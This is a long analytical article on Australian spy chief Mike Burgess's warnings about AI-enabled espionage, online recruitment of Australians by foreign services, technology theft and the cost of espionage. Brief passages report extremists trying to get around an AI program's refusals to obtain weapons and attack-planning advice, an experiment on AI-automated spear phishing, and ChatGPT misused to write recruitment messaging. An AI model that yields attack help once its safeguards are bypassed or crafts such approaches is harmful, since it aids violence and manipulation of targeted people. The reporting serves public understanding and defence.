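# Mike Burgess on AI-enabled espionage and foreign interference against Australia

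## Who Mike Burgess is and what he says AI changes

Mike Burgess is Australia's Director-General of Security, the head of the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO). ASIO is the country's domestic security service, and its officers investigate threats inside Australia, including espionage (the theft of Australian information by or for a country seeking an advantage) and foreign interference (covert, deceptive or threatening activity on behalf of a foreign government, aimed at influencing Australian politics or controlling people in Australia). They cannot arrest or charge anyone; the police do that. Burgess regularly tells the public what foreign spies are doing, and in recent years his speeches have included warnings about artificial intelligence (AI). Most of those warnings are predictions, while the operations he describes in detail mostly involve human spies using ordinary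 online tools. It is therefore important to distinguish what ASIO has observed from what it forecasts.

### From signals intelligence to ASIO

The ASIO Act confines ASIO to seven "heads of security". *ASIO Annual Threat Assessment 2025* (Burgess, 2025) lists them as espionage, foreign interference, politically motivated violence (including terrorism), the promotion of communal violence, sabotage, attacks on the defence system and serious threats to border integrity. When ASIO began work in 1949, its main concerns were espionage and sabotage. Terrorism took priority in the 2000s, and espionage and foreign interference overtook it in the 2020s.

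Burgess started out as an electronics engineer in Adelaide and spent most of his career in Defence. Before ASIO, he ran the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect Australian networks. According to the biography that accompanies his *2025 Lowy Lecture* (2025), he has experience in code making, code breaking, cyber security and counter-intelligence, and became the fourteenth Director-General of Security in September 2019. The Labor government kept him on when it came to power in 2022 and renewed his term in 2024. Intelligence Online's *Mike Burgess, indétrônable gardien du temple d'une sécurité australienne sous tension* (2026) reported that a commission of inquiry called him to appear after the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in December 2025, the deadliest on Australian soil.

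Burgess was interested in AI before the current generation of chatbots. In July 2018, the day after ASD became a statutory agency, Burgess (2018), in *Director-General ASD speech to ASPI Artificial Intelligence Master Class*, called himself "an enthusiastic amateur" in AI. He had worked on projects that used unsupervised machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data without labelled examples, and he thought such software could spot anomalies in network traffic far better than people could. He already disliked the hype, and he worried about how much a machine might do alone. A computer can offer an analyst options, or it can act and inform a person who can override it. He found the idea of a computer that decides everything and ignores the human "a little scary".

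Burgess hardly mentioned hostile states using AI in that speech. He said every intelligence agency, including his own, would be thinking about how to exploit it, but he mostly discussed how it could help ASD's staff, who had more data than they could read.

### The annual speech

Before Burgess, ASIO's heads rarely spoke outside closed briefings. He gave the first Annual Threat Assessment in 2020. In that speech, published in The Strategist as *ASIO director-general’s annual threat assessment*, he promised to be open about the service's work and said he believed in "sunlight and transparency". The speech has since become a regular event, and he now gives others as well. Corera, Bassi and Taylor (2025), in *ASIO’s step-up in warning frequency means we are less secure*, counted three major addresses by early November 2025 and interpreted the growing frequency as a sign of a worse security environment.

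Burgess's Annual Threat Assessment speeches are only partly meant to inform the public. The Strategist's *Many, varied audiences for ASIO's Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) identified several groups he addressed in the seventh speech, in June 2026: foreign intelligence services, security clearance holders, lawyers and private investigators who might take a foreign government's money, journalists, and potential ASIO recruits. He recruits openly, and in both 2025 and 2026 he named the kinds of vacancies ASIO was advertising. He also openly threatens foreign services. In 2025 he told them that ASIO's response to their operations could include publicity, "something I know you hate". The Lowy Institute noted that he had used the 2024 speech to disrupt a foreign unit he called the "A-team".

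A speech with that many uses is a selective record. Burgess chooses which cases to declassify, and he usually leaves out the names and dates that would let an outsider check them. Stories in which ASIO catches somebody serve all his purposes, unlike inconclusive investigations, which serve none. He also has an incentive to forecast too many threats, because a security chief will suffer more for failing to mention a threat than for warning of one that never arrives. However, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, who oversees ASIO with powers close to those of a royal commission, can examine the material behind the public account.

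### What he predicted in April 2024

Burgess set out his main position on AI at the National Press Club in Canberra on 24 April 2024, where he called it "HOT: equal parts Hype, Opportunity and Threat" (Burgess 2024). By hype he meant that marketers claimed more for AI than it could then do, and he added that much of what they called AI was not AI. The opportunity was likely gains across society, from the economy to health care. The threat was that the tools that make honest people more productive also make spies and terrorists more productive.

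He then gave ASIO's formal judgement that AI "will allow a step change in adversary capability", meaning a jump rather than steady improvement. Burgess did not say when this would happen or how to measure it, so the claim is hard to test. The specific predictions behind it are easier to examine.

One item on his list concerned extremism, and ASIO had already observed it. Extremists outside Australia had asked a commercially available AI program for advice on building weapons and planning attacks. When a program refused, they tried to get around its safeguards. Burgess did not say whether they obtained anything useful. He also expected AI to make radicalisation easier and faster. Daily Maverick's *Australia’s spy chief warns AI set to inflame radicalisation* reported similar warnings from the heads of the FBI and Britain's MI5.

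Everything Burgess said about foreign spies using AI was a forecast. He expected more espionage, partly because AI would improve spies' methods and partly because it would give governments new reasons to steal. They would want bulk personal data to help build their own AI systems, and information about rival AI technologies. A government can act on these motives without using AI, for example by sending a human agent or an ordinary hacker to steal a competitor's designs. The theft of an AI design would therefore bear out his forecast about motives without showing that AI had improved spies' methods.

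The prediction about recruitment had a firmer basis. Two months earlier Burgess had described an operation ASIO had seen, in which a foreign intelligence service groomed Australians on a professional networking site. The spies sent everyone much the same pitch. AI, he said, would "likely empower much more bespoke, personalised social engineering". Social engineering means manipulating a person into giving up information or access. A recruiter who contacts thousands of people must either write one message for all of them or spend hours studying each, and software that can read a profile and draft a suitable approach removes much of the need to choose. The prediction is a plausible extension of a real operation, but in April 2024 the tailoring had not been observed.

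Burgess also expected adversaries to use AI to search large datasets for weaknesses in people, software and critical infrastructure, but he gave no example. A personal weakness might be a debt or grievance that shows up only when someone combines several leaked databases. A software weakness would be a flaw that lets an intruder in. Confirming these two uses of AI would require quite different evidence, and a security service could easily see one become common before the other.

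His last prediction about foreign states was that AI would help their services run disinformation campaigns, which spread false content deliberately to deceive, that were "more prolific, more credible and more effective". Researchers can establish volume most easily, by counting posts. Effect is much harder to establish, because a campaign can fill a platform with convincing material without changing anyone's mind. Burgess called the items on his list "likelihoods", which ASIO was monitoring.

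Burgess spent much of the rest of the address asking technology companies to help ASIO read particular encrypted messages when it holds a warrant. He said end-to-end encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, damaged ASIO's coverage in virtually all of its priority counter-terrorism and counter-espionage cases. The usual objection is that giving one investigator access weakens privacy for every user. Burgess answered that privacy is "important but not absolute" and that he wanted tightly targeted access without back doors or new laws, but he left it to the companies to work out how to provide it.

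### How ASIO uses AI itself

In the same address, Burgess suggested that AI may be the best defence against an adversary's AI. He confirmed that ASIO had used it for some years, chiefly to cope with the volume of information. He said finding one important piece of intelligence had become like searching for a needle in "a field of haystacks", and that software could identify worrying patterns and relationships in minutes or hours instead of weeks or months. He gave no example of this exposing a spy. He insisted that the software assists staff without replacing them, that strict ethical controls apply, and that a process may draw on data and technology but "will always be human-led".

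ASIO (2026) is a little less absolute in a transparency statement it reviewed that February. It acknowledges that it must delegate some routine, large-scale tasks to AI because the volume of data is growing. People remain accountable for decisions. How much they are involved depends on the use, and ASIO takes particular care when a decision would significantly affect an individual. It also accepts that all AI has biases, which it tries to understand and, where it can, reduce. This is closer than "human-led" might suggest to the middle setting in Burgess's 2018 scheme, where the machine acts and a person can step in.

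Outside reviews have been broadly favourable but general. The Inspector-General's office (IGIS, 2024) looked at six intelligence agencies, including ASIO, and found that their use of AI varied in maturity and that they were adopting it cautiously, to support human judgement. The PJCIS, the parliamentary committee that reviews the agencies' spending, said it was reassured that they were planning carefully to use AI appropriately.

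### The outlook to 2030, and its early arrival

In February 2025 Burgess devoted the Annual Threat Assessment to the future for the first time, declassifying parts of ASIO's security outlook to 2030. The outlook comes from ASIO's Futures Team, whose analysts combine classified intelligence with open sources and expert advice. Burgess compared their work to climate science, because they chart long-term shifts rather than forecast particular storms. ASIO expected the security environment to become more "dynamic, diverse and degraded" over the following five years. It expected espionage and foreign interference, already at extreme levels, to intensify with the help of technology, "particularly Artificial Intelligence and deeper online pools of personal data" available to foreign services. Burgess also named deepfakes as a threat to trust in institutions.

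This was a shorter version of the 2024 message, with more emphasis on data. Pairing AI with data makes sense because a tool for finding vulnerable people is of little use without records to search, and those records accumulate whether or not any spy is using AI on them yet.

Burgess argued that such forecasts deserve attention by listing earlier ones that had proved correct. They covered the growth of nationalist and racist extremism, the radicalisation of young Australians, the spread of grievance and conspiracy beliefs, the consequences of withdrawal from Afghanistan, and spikes in politically motivated violence. The list is respectable, but Burgess chose it himself, and nothing on it concerns technology or espionage. ASIO's record on extremism is weak evidence of how well it can predict what foreign intelligence services will do with AI.

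By November 2025 his language was stronger, though he still spoke mostly about what AI could do. Shvets and Scherer, in *Australia's spy boss warned of a Russian threat*, quoted his concern in the Lowy Lecture that AI could take online radicalisation and disinformation "to entirely new levels". In the same lecture he announced a more familiar kind of discovery, that ASIO had connected some pro-Russian influencers living in Australia to a media outlet abroad, which Russian intelligence almost certainly directs. Reporting on his speech to a business forum a week later, McKay wrote in *Australia's top spy calls out China for sabotage threat* that AI "is fuelling" an increase in espionage and in the potential for sabotage. Taken at face value, that describes something already happening rather than a forecast. But the wording is McKay's, and the remarks McKay went on to quote are about Chinese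 state hackers and do not mention AI.

The next assessment came on 24 June 2026, sixteen months into a five-year outlook. Burgess recalled his prediction of a more dynamic, diverse and degraded environment and added, "Unfortunately, we are already there." *The changing Australian threat landscape* (Gunaratna, 2026) reproduces the text, in which he cited surges of communal violence, preparations for sabotage, extreme levels of espionage and foreign interference, and a terrorism problem that the official threat scale no longer described well. To show his staff's workload, he described an ordinary week that included a foreign government's ten-year campaign to force a man home, Iran's use of criminals to attack Jewish sites, state hackers inside the network of a critical infrastructure provider, and a spy who posed as a consultant to get at AUKUS, the defence technology partnership with Britain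 and the United States. He attributed none of these to AI. He mentioned AI once, near the end, as one of the "new tools and techniques" that ASIO was "aggressively adopting".

Burgess's omission of AI from his June 2026 speech is not a retraction. Bondi dominated the speech, and with twenty or thirty minutes and a grieving audience, he had to leave things out. The National Intelligence Community's *Director-General of Security Annual Threat Assessment 2026* (2026), the official summary, also lists terrorism, sabotage, espionage and foreign interference without mentioning AI. Still, Burgess does tell the public when a forecast has come true. In February 2025 he said Australia was getting closer to the threshold for high-impact sabotage, and that November, as SBS News' *$1 billion per incident* reported, he returned to the phrase to say "we're there now". He said nothing equivalent about AI-enabled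 espionage in the June 2026 speech.

Burgess's old agency, ASD, called AI "the defining force in the cyber threat landscape" of the past year in its annual cyber threat report, which The Straits Times covered on 27 October in *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). ASD said AI was letting malicious actors, including state-sponsored hackers, find vulnerabilities faster and exploit them on a greater scale. It was therefore reporting as already happening what the 2024 forecast had predicted about weaknesses in software. ASD also issued more than 4,400 warnings of potentially malicious activity in the year, up 80 per cent, but that total does not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not. The finding about software flaws also does not show whether foreign services have become any better at finding and winning over vulnerable people.

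## How foreign spies recruit Australians online

Burgess has given detailed, start-to-finish accounts of two online attempts to recruit Australians. He disclosed the first in February 2024. Two months later he predicted that AI would let spies tailor their approaches, and in June 2026 he disclosed the second attempt. Comparing the two shows how much the method changed and where AI could have made a difference.

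### The A-team

In 2024 Burgess said that a team inside one foreign intelligence service had Australia as its priority target. ASIO called it the A-team, for "Australia team", and had identified its members. They searched professional networking sites for people with access to privileged information and wrote to them under names such as Sophy, Amy, Ben and Eric. They posed as consultants, headhunters, academics, think tank researchers or local government officials, sometimes from Data 31, a company that did not exist. (The name resembles that of Data61, a real research arm of Australia's national science agency.)

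The spies most often offered thousands of dollars for reports on Australian trade, politics, foreign policy or defence, and more for anything "inside" or "exclusive". They approached students, businesspeople, police and public servants at every level of government, as well as people who held secrets. If a target replied, the spies tried to move the conversation to an encrypted messaging app, and later they might offer a trip abroad to meet in person.

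Burgess illustrated the method with a real exchange from 2023. Sophy from Data 31 sent an unsolicited message to an Australian he called Ian, offering part-time consulting work and asking for insights into foreign policy, trade and risk. Ian was interested and asked what sort of information Sophy needed. Sophy asked for material that was not available online, asked about his contacts in government and suggested he not mention who he was working for. When Ian asked about pay, Sophy hinted that inside information would earn more and proposed a meeting outside Australia, all expenses paid. ASIO intervened before Ian disclosed any secrets. Burgess said only that it "did not end well" for Ian, and did not explain how ASIO had found out.

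The A-team's most damaging known success depended much less on the internet. Several years before the speech, it recruited a former Australian politician who, according to Burgess, sold out their country, party and former colleagues. The politician proposed bringing a member of a prime minister's family into the spies' orbit, but that plan did not go ahead. In another scheme that did, leading academics and political figures travelled to an overseas conference at the organisers' expense. There, A-team members posing as bureaucrats openly asked who had access to government documents. Within weeks, one academic was giving the team information about Australia's defence and national security priorities. An aspiring politician described his party's factions and named its up-and-comers. ASIO helped the Australians who didn't know whom they were dealing with to get out, and cut the links between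 the service and those who did know.

Late in 2023, the A-team's leader thought he was grooming another Australian online, but he was dealing with an ASIO officer, who eventually revealed himself and told the leader to stop.

Journalists have since found independent traces of Data 31. Information Age's *Chinese spies use LinkedIn to target Australian officials* (2026) summarised an ABC investigation based on records of LinkedIn accounts used by alleged Chinese spies. The Australian Federal Police had obtained the records while investigating Alexander Csergo, a marketing executive. Csergo was living in Shanghai in late 2021 when someone claiming to represent a firm called Nesa Consulting approached him on LinkedIn. Prosecutors said he later met two people and wrote reports for them in exchange for cash. Taipei Times' *Australia jails man who compiled reports for China* (2026) reported that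 a Sydney court sentenced him in September 2026 to more than three years in prison for reckless foreign interference.

Profiles claiming to represent Data 31 contacted at least seven Australians, including three retired police officers. One message began, "We are looking for security expert consultant employment". More valuable targets sometimes gave the accounts too much help. An employee of Austrade, the government's trade promotion agency, replied that he could not accept payment because of his job, but offered to introduce the sender to people in his network.

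These records support Burgess's description of the method more than his claims about its scale. He said that spies could send hundreds of friend requests a day and that thousands of Australians had received them. The accounts the ABC examined had nearly 60 connections between 2016 and 2025. These figures are compatible, since a connection is a request somebody accepted and the police had records from only several accounts, but the larger numbers still depend on ASIO's own claims.

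### The AUKUS approach

The second operation began similarly. In the speech that Gunaratna reproduced, Burgess said a spy posing as a consultant had approached an Australian security clearance holder online and paid for two reports on Australia's relations with its Pacific neighbours. Once the spy believed the official would keep cooperating, she offered money for inside information on AUKUS.

She asked about progress on Pillar 1, the nuclear-powered submarines, and about the technologies of Pillar 2, under which the three countries jointly develop other advanced military capabilities. She also wanted to know how much they were investing, what Australia's strategic ambitions were, how well the three governments were getting on and where Australian public opinion was heading. Much of that is political judgement, which an official could provide without copying any classified documents.

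The clearance holder became suspicious, reported the contact and handed over the money already paid. ASIO officers learned from the interview how the foreign service worked and what it did not know. They then borrowed the official's phone and rang the spy in her home country. She answered, expecting her target. The officers told her they knew who she was, demanded that she stop, summarised Australia's espionage laws and mentioned that Burgess might discuss the matter publicly. She hung up. ASIO also complained directly to her service, in case she had not reported the call.

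Most of this was familiar from the 2024 speech, except that the target decided to report it. Burgess said that foreign services were also using "less scaled but more sophisticated techniques" against AUKUS. He did not describe them, so there is no way to know whether they involve AI.

Other evidence suggests that the method had changed by then, though not necessarily because of AI. On 3 June 2026, according to MI5's *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026), ASIO and its counterparts in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) jointly warned about recruitment by China's military intelligence services. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* explained that recruiters who once wrote to targets were increasingly placing job advertisements and waiting for applicants. They ranked the résumés by likely access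 to sensitive information, asked about government contacts in online interviews and assigned a trial report. They then told successful applicants that the client wanted more privileged material. They paid from a few hundred to several thousand dollars a report. China's foreign ministry called the allegation "entirely fabricated".

A month later, Intelligence Online's *Pour leurs opérations sur LinkedIn, les espions chinois recrutent des relais étrangers* (2026) described the threat in the bulletin as real but already dated. It reported that Beijing was developing foreign intermediaries, whose activity is harder to attribute to China. Hiring people as intermediaries is an old way to avoid getting caught.

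### Where AI would help a recruiter

The most obvious use of AI in recruitment is finding targets. An intelligence service that advertises jobs may receive far more résumés than its officers can read closely, and a language model can sort them by employer, project and probable access. *Covert Connections*, an article on LinkedIn recruitment published by the US Air Force's Air University, observes that advances in AI make personal information easier to analyse. It bases this on what the technology can do, not on an experiment. Recruiters needed only a search box to find the thousands of Australians who stated outright that they held a security clearance. Software becomes more useful as people disclose less, because it can infer what they have left out from their career histories.

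AI would also improve the false identity and the opening message. The Data 31 message to the retired police officers reads like a poor translation, which any current chatbot would fix. In 2024 Burgess listed the "cut and paste approach" among the signs that should alert a target, along with unexpected friend requests and offers that are too good to be true. Tailored messages would remove the cut-and-paste sign but would do little about the other two. LinkedIn can also still look for fake accounts, however well their owners write.

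A language model can competently summarise Australia's relations with the Pacific in minutes, so a foreign service has little reason to pay an official for a summary, and probably never had much. But commissioning a harmless report still shows the recruiter who is willing, and gets the target used to taking money and fulfilling requests. The spy eventually wants material that is not in any model's training data. The *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin*, published by New Zealand's security service (NZSIS), describes requests progressing from a harmless topic to military issues or government decision-making, by which time the target may already have shared too much.

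Once spies move their conversations to an encrypted app, AI could let each of them keep up many more at once. It would not make the conversations more secret, since encryption already stops ASIO from reading them unless the app's owner helps.

The later stages of recruitment still require people. Someone has to meet the target abroad, and the A-team's conference needed a venue, air fares and several spies to impersonate bureaucrats. Software could draft the invitations, but the former politician was valuable because of a network of friends and colleagues who trusted someone they knew.

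Better writing would not have saved the AUKUS operation either. Burgess did not say exactly what made the official suspicious, but a consultant who moves from asking about the Pacific to asking about submarine secrets reveals the purpose of the approach, however well the messages are written. So does Sophy's request that Ian keep quiet about his employer. Advice to ask why a stranger wants non-public information should stay useful after advice to look for bad English and generic flattery stops working.

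AI could also weaken ASIO's response. Both operations ended with an ASIO officer confronting a human spy, who then had to explain the failure to a superior. A foreign service that uses software for the early conversations exposes fewer officers to that embarrassment.

### Evidence on AI-written approaches

The best-known experiment on tailored messages is already dated, because it used models that are now more than two years old. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 participants and counted how many clicked a link. In the control group, which received generic phishing emails, 12 per cent clicked. The figure was 54 per cent for emails that human experts had tailored to the recipient, and the same for emails from an AI system that researched the recipient and wrote the message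 unaided. When a person checked the system's work, it was 56 per cent. With about 25 people in each group, the difference between 54 and 56 per cent is too small to be meaningful, but the gap between either figure and the control is hard to attribute to chance.

Later commercial results were similar. Hoxhunt, which sells phishing training, reported in 2025 that its AI agents had become 24 per cent more effective than its human specialists at fooling its users, having been 31 per cent less effective in 2023. Hoxhunt has a commercial interest in customers worrying about AI phishing, although its 2023 result gave them less reason to worry.

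Both tests measured clicks, which take a second and have no consequences that the person can see. Ian's recruiter needed him to keep replying, take money, hide the arrangement and board a plane. The experiments are therefore good evidence that AI can write a convincing first message cheaply, but they provide very little evidence of how many people who reply will go on to reveal confidential information.

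OpenAI's June 2025 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* provides some direct evidence of AI use. OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts, probably of Chinese origin, whose users posed as journalists and geopolitical analysts. They used ChatGPT to translate messages from Chinese into English and to generate what looked like marketing material advertising the use of social engineering to recruit intelligence sources. This resembles the A-team's work, but the report describes only attempts and a sales pitch. Much of the use was also translation, which would correct the English in Data 31's offer without making it more personal.

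AI tools therefore seem able to tailor recruitment approaches as Burgess predicted, and the larger intelligence services are very likely using them. His 2026 case does not show whether they have used them this way in Australia. He did not quote the spy's first message, so nobody outside ASIO can tell whether it was personal or generic, or whether a person or AI wrote it.

### How many Australians advertise their access

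Burgess has repeatedly complained that Australians make the recruiter's search too easy. In 2023 his staff scanned the best-known professional networking sites and found nearly 16,000 Australians declaring a security clearance and another thousand revealing that they worked in the intelligence community, figures reported by both iStart's *Spy boss* and the Camden Courier. In 2021, more than 22,000 people were advertising their access. In February 2024 Burgess counted 14,000 with a clearance or a job in intelligence on a single site, which The Canberra Times said was thought to be LinkedIn.

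By July 2025 the numbers were much lower. RNZ (2025) quoted Burgess as saying that nearly 2,500 people boasted of a security clearance and 1,300 claimed to work in the national security community. About 7,000 mentioned working in the defence sector, and close to 400 explicitly said they worked on AUKUS. The next morning Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said in ABC Radio National's *Radio interview* (2025) that the number of people "publicly declaring they have a security clearance" had fallen by 85 per cent since Burgess first raised the matter. Burke did not give the two underlying figures, but they can be worked out.

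| Earlier count | July 2025 count | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2021: 22,000 advertising access | 2,500 with a clearance | 89% |
| 2023: 16,000 with a clearance | 2,500 with a clearance | 84% |
| 2023: 17,000 with a clearance or intelligence job | 3,800 with a clearance or national security job | 78% |
| 2024: 14,000 with a clearance or intelligence job | 3,800 with a clearance or national security job | 73% |
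| 2024: 14,000 with a clearance or intelligence job | 2,500 with a clearance only | 82% |

The 2023 count of clearances is the starting figure that fits. It measures the same thing as the 2025 count and matches Burke's wording, and because both figures were "nearly" the round number, the true fall could easily be 85 per cent. Starting from the better-known 14,000 gives a fall of 82 per cent, but only if the 2025 count excludes people who mentioned a job without a clearance. Including them reduces the fall to about three-quarters, though this estimate is rough because some people may appear in both 2025 groups and "national security" may be broader than "intelligence".

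Even the lowest of these is a large improvement, and most of it came after the A-team speech. Burgess's publicity and the warning that ASIO circulated across the public service may both have helped, but we can't tell from the counts how much each contributed. Burke wanted to go further. In the Department of Home Affairs' *TV Interview* (2025), he said that ASIO, which was taking over security vetting, would make silence on social media a condition of a top secret clearance, and that people who broke this condition would lose their clearance.

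The 85 per cent figure measures only one kind of exposure. Someone who deletes the words "security clearance" but leaves a job title, an employer and the name of a submarine program avoids little more than a keyword search for that phrase. The 7,000 defence profiles are the larger problem if recruiters have software that can read them. Burgess gave no earlier count, so it is unclear whether that number is rising or falling.

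### Cases without names

Burgess did not name the A-team's country or the politician it recruited. Ben Scott of the Australian National University, writing for the Lowy Institute, said the speech had "kicked off a guessing game" that might have obscured its real message. Peter Dutton, then leader of the opposition, and Joe Hockey, a former treasurer, wanted Burgess to identify the politician, because silence left every other former politician under suspicion. International Intrigue's *Australia’s spooks just dropped an explosive annual ‘Threat Assessment’* raised the concern that the Australian public had accepted the speech largely without criticism and was hardly debating the trade-offs free societies make with their spies.

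Burgess said he declassified the case so that Australians would recognise such an approach and the A-team's superiors would know that ASIO had exposed the team. Neither purpose requires names, because a public servant can learn to distrust a consultant like Sophy without knowing which government employs her, and the spies would recognise themselves. Caines writes in *Foreign intelligence service has Australia as its priority target* that the label "A-team" was a way to avoid revealing the country. After the speech, Burgess said that identifying the politician could help the foreign service work out how ASIO had discovered its activities.

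Burgess also said that several of those involved should be grateful that the espionage and foreign interference laws are not retrospective. If the politician's conduct predated the laws, prosecutors could not use them, and naming the politician would have been a public accusation with no trial to follow. That is a fair reason for caution, but it also means that the most serious allegation in the speech may never receive the scrutiny that Csergo's case did, with a named defendant whose lawyers could challenge the evidence.

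The case for concealing the country has become weaker, because ASIO put its name to a bulletin accusing China of this method and the ABC has linked Data 31 to alleged Chinese spies. Three weeks after that bulletin, Burgess still did not name the country behind the AUKUS approach. It is not necessarily China, since he said in the same passage that AUKUS was the top target even for some nations Australia considers friendly.

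## How foreign states steal Australian technology

According to Burgess, foreign states take Australian research, trade secrets and defence technology by paying people with access, hacking into networks, sending visitors into places they should not enter, and trying to buy their way in. He has accused China more directly than any other country.

In October 2023 the FBI hosted the heads of the Five Eyes security services in California for a meeting on emerging technology, their first public appearance together. Burgess accused the Chinese government of the "most sustained, scaled and sophisticated theft of intellectual property" in human history, a ranking nobody could verify. He accepted that every country spies, but said this went well beyond traditional espionage. AP's *Australian spy chief criticizes China for IP theft and political meddling* reported in November 2025 that he was still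 accusing China's security services of widespread theft and intended to keep doing so.

The five services also used the meeting to launch Secure Innovation, advice for young technology companies, which often have valuable ideas but no security staff. Secure Innovation advises founders to learn who might want their work, put a senior person in charge of security and protect their most important assets. It also advises them to check who an investor, supplier or customer really is before sharing anything, and to revisit these steps when they hire or expand overseas.

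### The Hawke Lecture

Burgess gave many more examples in the annual Hawke Lecture in Adelaide on 31 July 2025. Some of the thefts needed almost no technology. AAP reported that a visiting academic with links to a foreign government broke into a restricted laboratory and filmed sensitive technology. A member of an overseas delegation visiting a horticultural facility snapped branches off a rare and valuable fruit tree. Burgess said the stolen branches had "almost certainly" let scientists in the other country replicate two decades of Australian research.

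Burgess described one defence contractor's case in more detail, and Cyber Daily's *ASIO boss confirms multiple defence industry companies targeted by foreign espionage* (2025) quoted most of his account. The company had invented a world-leading product, and sales boomed, then suddenly collapsed. Customers began sending faulty units to its repair centre, where staff found they were cheap copies. A year earlier, an enthusiastic local at an overseas defence event had insisted on sharing files from a USB stick with a company representative. The stick infected the representative's laptop with malware, and hackers stole the blueprints. A state-owned enterprise mass-produced the copies, which cost the Australian company millions of dollars in sales.

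Other hackers wanted commercial information. They broke into a law firm involved in sensitive government-related litigation, and into an industry body that held information about exports and foreign investment. In the most expensive case, they stole from a major exporter and gave their country an advantage in contract negotiations. Burgess said this cost Australia hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *As war tensions rise, Australia’s ASIO spy chief ramps up “espionage” scare* (2025), a World Socialist Web Site article that is hostile to ASIO and calls his claims flimsy.

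Burgess said less in the lecture about insiders and purchased access. One foreign service told several agents and their relatives to apply for Australian government jobs, including in national security. Companies connected to intelligence services tried to buy sensitive personal data and land near military sites, and to collaborate with researchers on sensitive technologies. Burgess said the companies "sought" these things, so they may not have got them.

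Burgess was less certain about one case. He said an Australian company had developed an expensive military capability, and soon afterwards another country unveiled a prototype with "unmistakable similarities". He could not say categorically that espionage was involved, but added that spy chiefs "do not believe in coincidences". Engineers working on the same problem sometimes arrive at similar designs, so the resemblance is much weaker evidence than the stolen blueprints.

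Burgess again named China, Russia and Iran as active in Australia. SBS's *A 'present, costly danger'* quoted him as saying Australians would be "genuinely shocked" by how many other countries were trying too. But he did not say which country was behind any of the new cases, and few are likely to reach court. Three people were facing espionage-related charges at the time. He argued that cancelling a visa or knocking on a door can work better than a long prosecution, particularly when the spy is abroad.

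Burgess's main evidence that the problem was growing was that ASIO had disrupted 24 major espionage and foreign interference operations in three years. Dziedzic (2025), in *'Spying at unprecedented levels'*, reported that this was more than in the previous eight years combined. However, ASIO's annual report recorded 12 major disruptions in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Subtracting the 11 from 2023 leaves only 13 for the other two years, so unless ASIO changed its definition of "major", the pace of disruptions has slowed. This doesn't necessarily mean there was less spying, because foreign services may have become harder to catch, or ASIO may have spent longer on each case.

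### How the cost reached A$12.5 billion

Burgess used the lecture to release the Australian Institute of Criminology's *The cost of espionage* (2025), an ASIO-funded study. In it, Anthony Morgan and Alexandra Voce estimated that espionage cost Australia at least A$12.5 billion in the 2023–24 financial year. They added the direct losses from known or suspected espionage to what governments, businesses and universities spent on preventing and responding to it. They published figures for most of the direct losses.

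| Direct loss, 2023–24 | Low estimate (A$ million) | High estimate (A$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets and other intellectual property stolen from businesses by hacking | 1,248 | 1,901 |
| Other costs of hacking to medium and large businesses | 762 | 1,194 |
| Intellectual property stolen from governments, non-profits and universities | 413 | 628 |
| Insiders in businesses | 267 | 325 |
| Insiders in universities | not given | 25 |
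| Other costs of hacking to universities | 10 | 15 |
| Total | about 2,700 | about 4,090 |

The researchers did not itemise the remaining A$8.4 billion to A$9.8 billion, at least two-thirds of the headline figure, because they had relied on sensitive and classified data. Most of it is presumably the cost of defence and response, although it also includes hacking losses at federal agencies. The defence costs cover security vetting, police work, ASIO's counter-espionage and part of the country's cyber security spending, so the measured cost of espionage rises if the government gives ASIO more money to catch spies.

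The stolen trade secrets, which Burgess said were worth nearly A$2 billion, make up about 15 per cent of the total. The researchers estimated the number of thefts rather than counting them. They started with an official survey of businesses that had suffered cyber incidents, then used a second survey to estimate how many had lost intellectual property. To value the losses, they used research that found that businesses with intellectual property rights were 1.6 times more profitable than those without, and assumed that theft would have the inverse effect. If that means dividing profits by 1.6, each victim would lose 37.5 per cent of its profit.

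To separate spies from criminals, they then used estimates by Verizon, an American telecommunications company, of the share of data breaches in each industry that were motivated by espionage. The central estimates were 20 per cent for manufacturing and 55 per cent for mining. Mining is also very profitable in Australia, and it accounts for more than 70 per cent of the estimated trade-secret losses. The figure of nearly A$2 billion, which is the top of a modelled range of lost profits, therefore depends heavily on mining.

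The estimate for stolen research has a weaker basis. The researchers found no credible figure for how often foreign states steal it, so they used plagiarism as a substitute. Journal editors had reported plagiarism in 2 to 5 per cent of submissions, and the researchers chose 2.5 per cent. They applied this to nearly A$20 billion of research spending, assumed that each dollar would have produced A$3.50 in benefits, and attributed roughly a quarter of the loss to foreign states. This gives a central estimate of A$459 million. But there is little reason to expect the rate of theft by spies to match the rate of plagiarism, because plagiarists want to publish what they take and spies want to keep the theft secret.

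The study also leaves out the cost of a lost military advantage or a government decision compromised by a foreign power, neither of which could be priced. It lacked the data to include foreign investment that never came, or the extra cost of avoiding a cheaper but riskier supplier. Its trade-secret estimate excludes banks and insurers for lack of profit figures. The study modelled harms that Australia may have prevented, such as a week-long digital disruption costing A$5.9 billion, but did not count them in the A$12.5 billion.

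### Doubts about the figure

The Strategist's *Espionage costs Australia more than $12.5 billion a year* called the estimate sophisticated, but Higginbottom (2025) argued in *ASIO's $12.5 billion espionage bill doesn't add up* that ASIO had paid for the research, supplied much of the evidence and then used the result to justify its budget. Outsiders cannot check the classified part, which is the largest. Higginbottom also objected that a supposedly conservative total relied on components described as "up to" an amount. The objection is fair, because the researchers do not say which end of each range they used to reach "at least" A$12.5 billion.

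Some of his other criticisms are overstated. He wrote that the researchers did not say how they distinguished state-sponsored espionage from ordinary cybercrime, but they published the shares they used for each industry. He also criticised the hypothetical prevented costs, which are not part of the total. His point about shared security spending is stronger. A company needs protection against criminals even if no spy is interested in it, and the researchers relied on expert judgement to decide how much of that spending to attribute to espionage.

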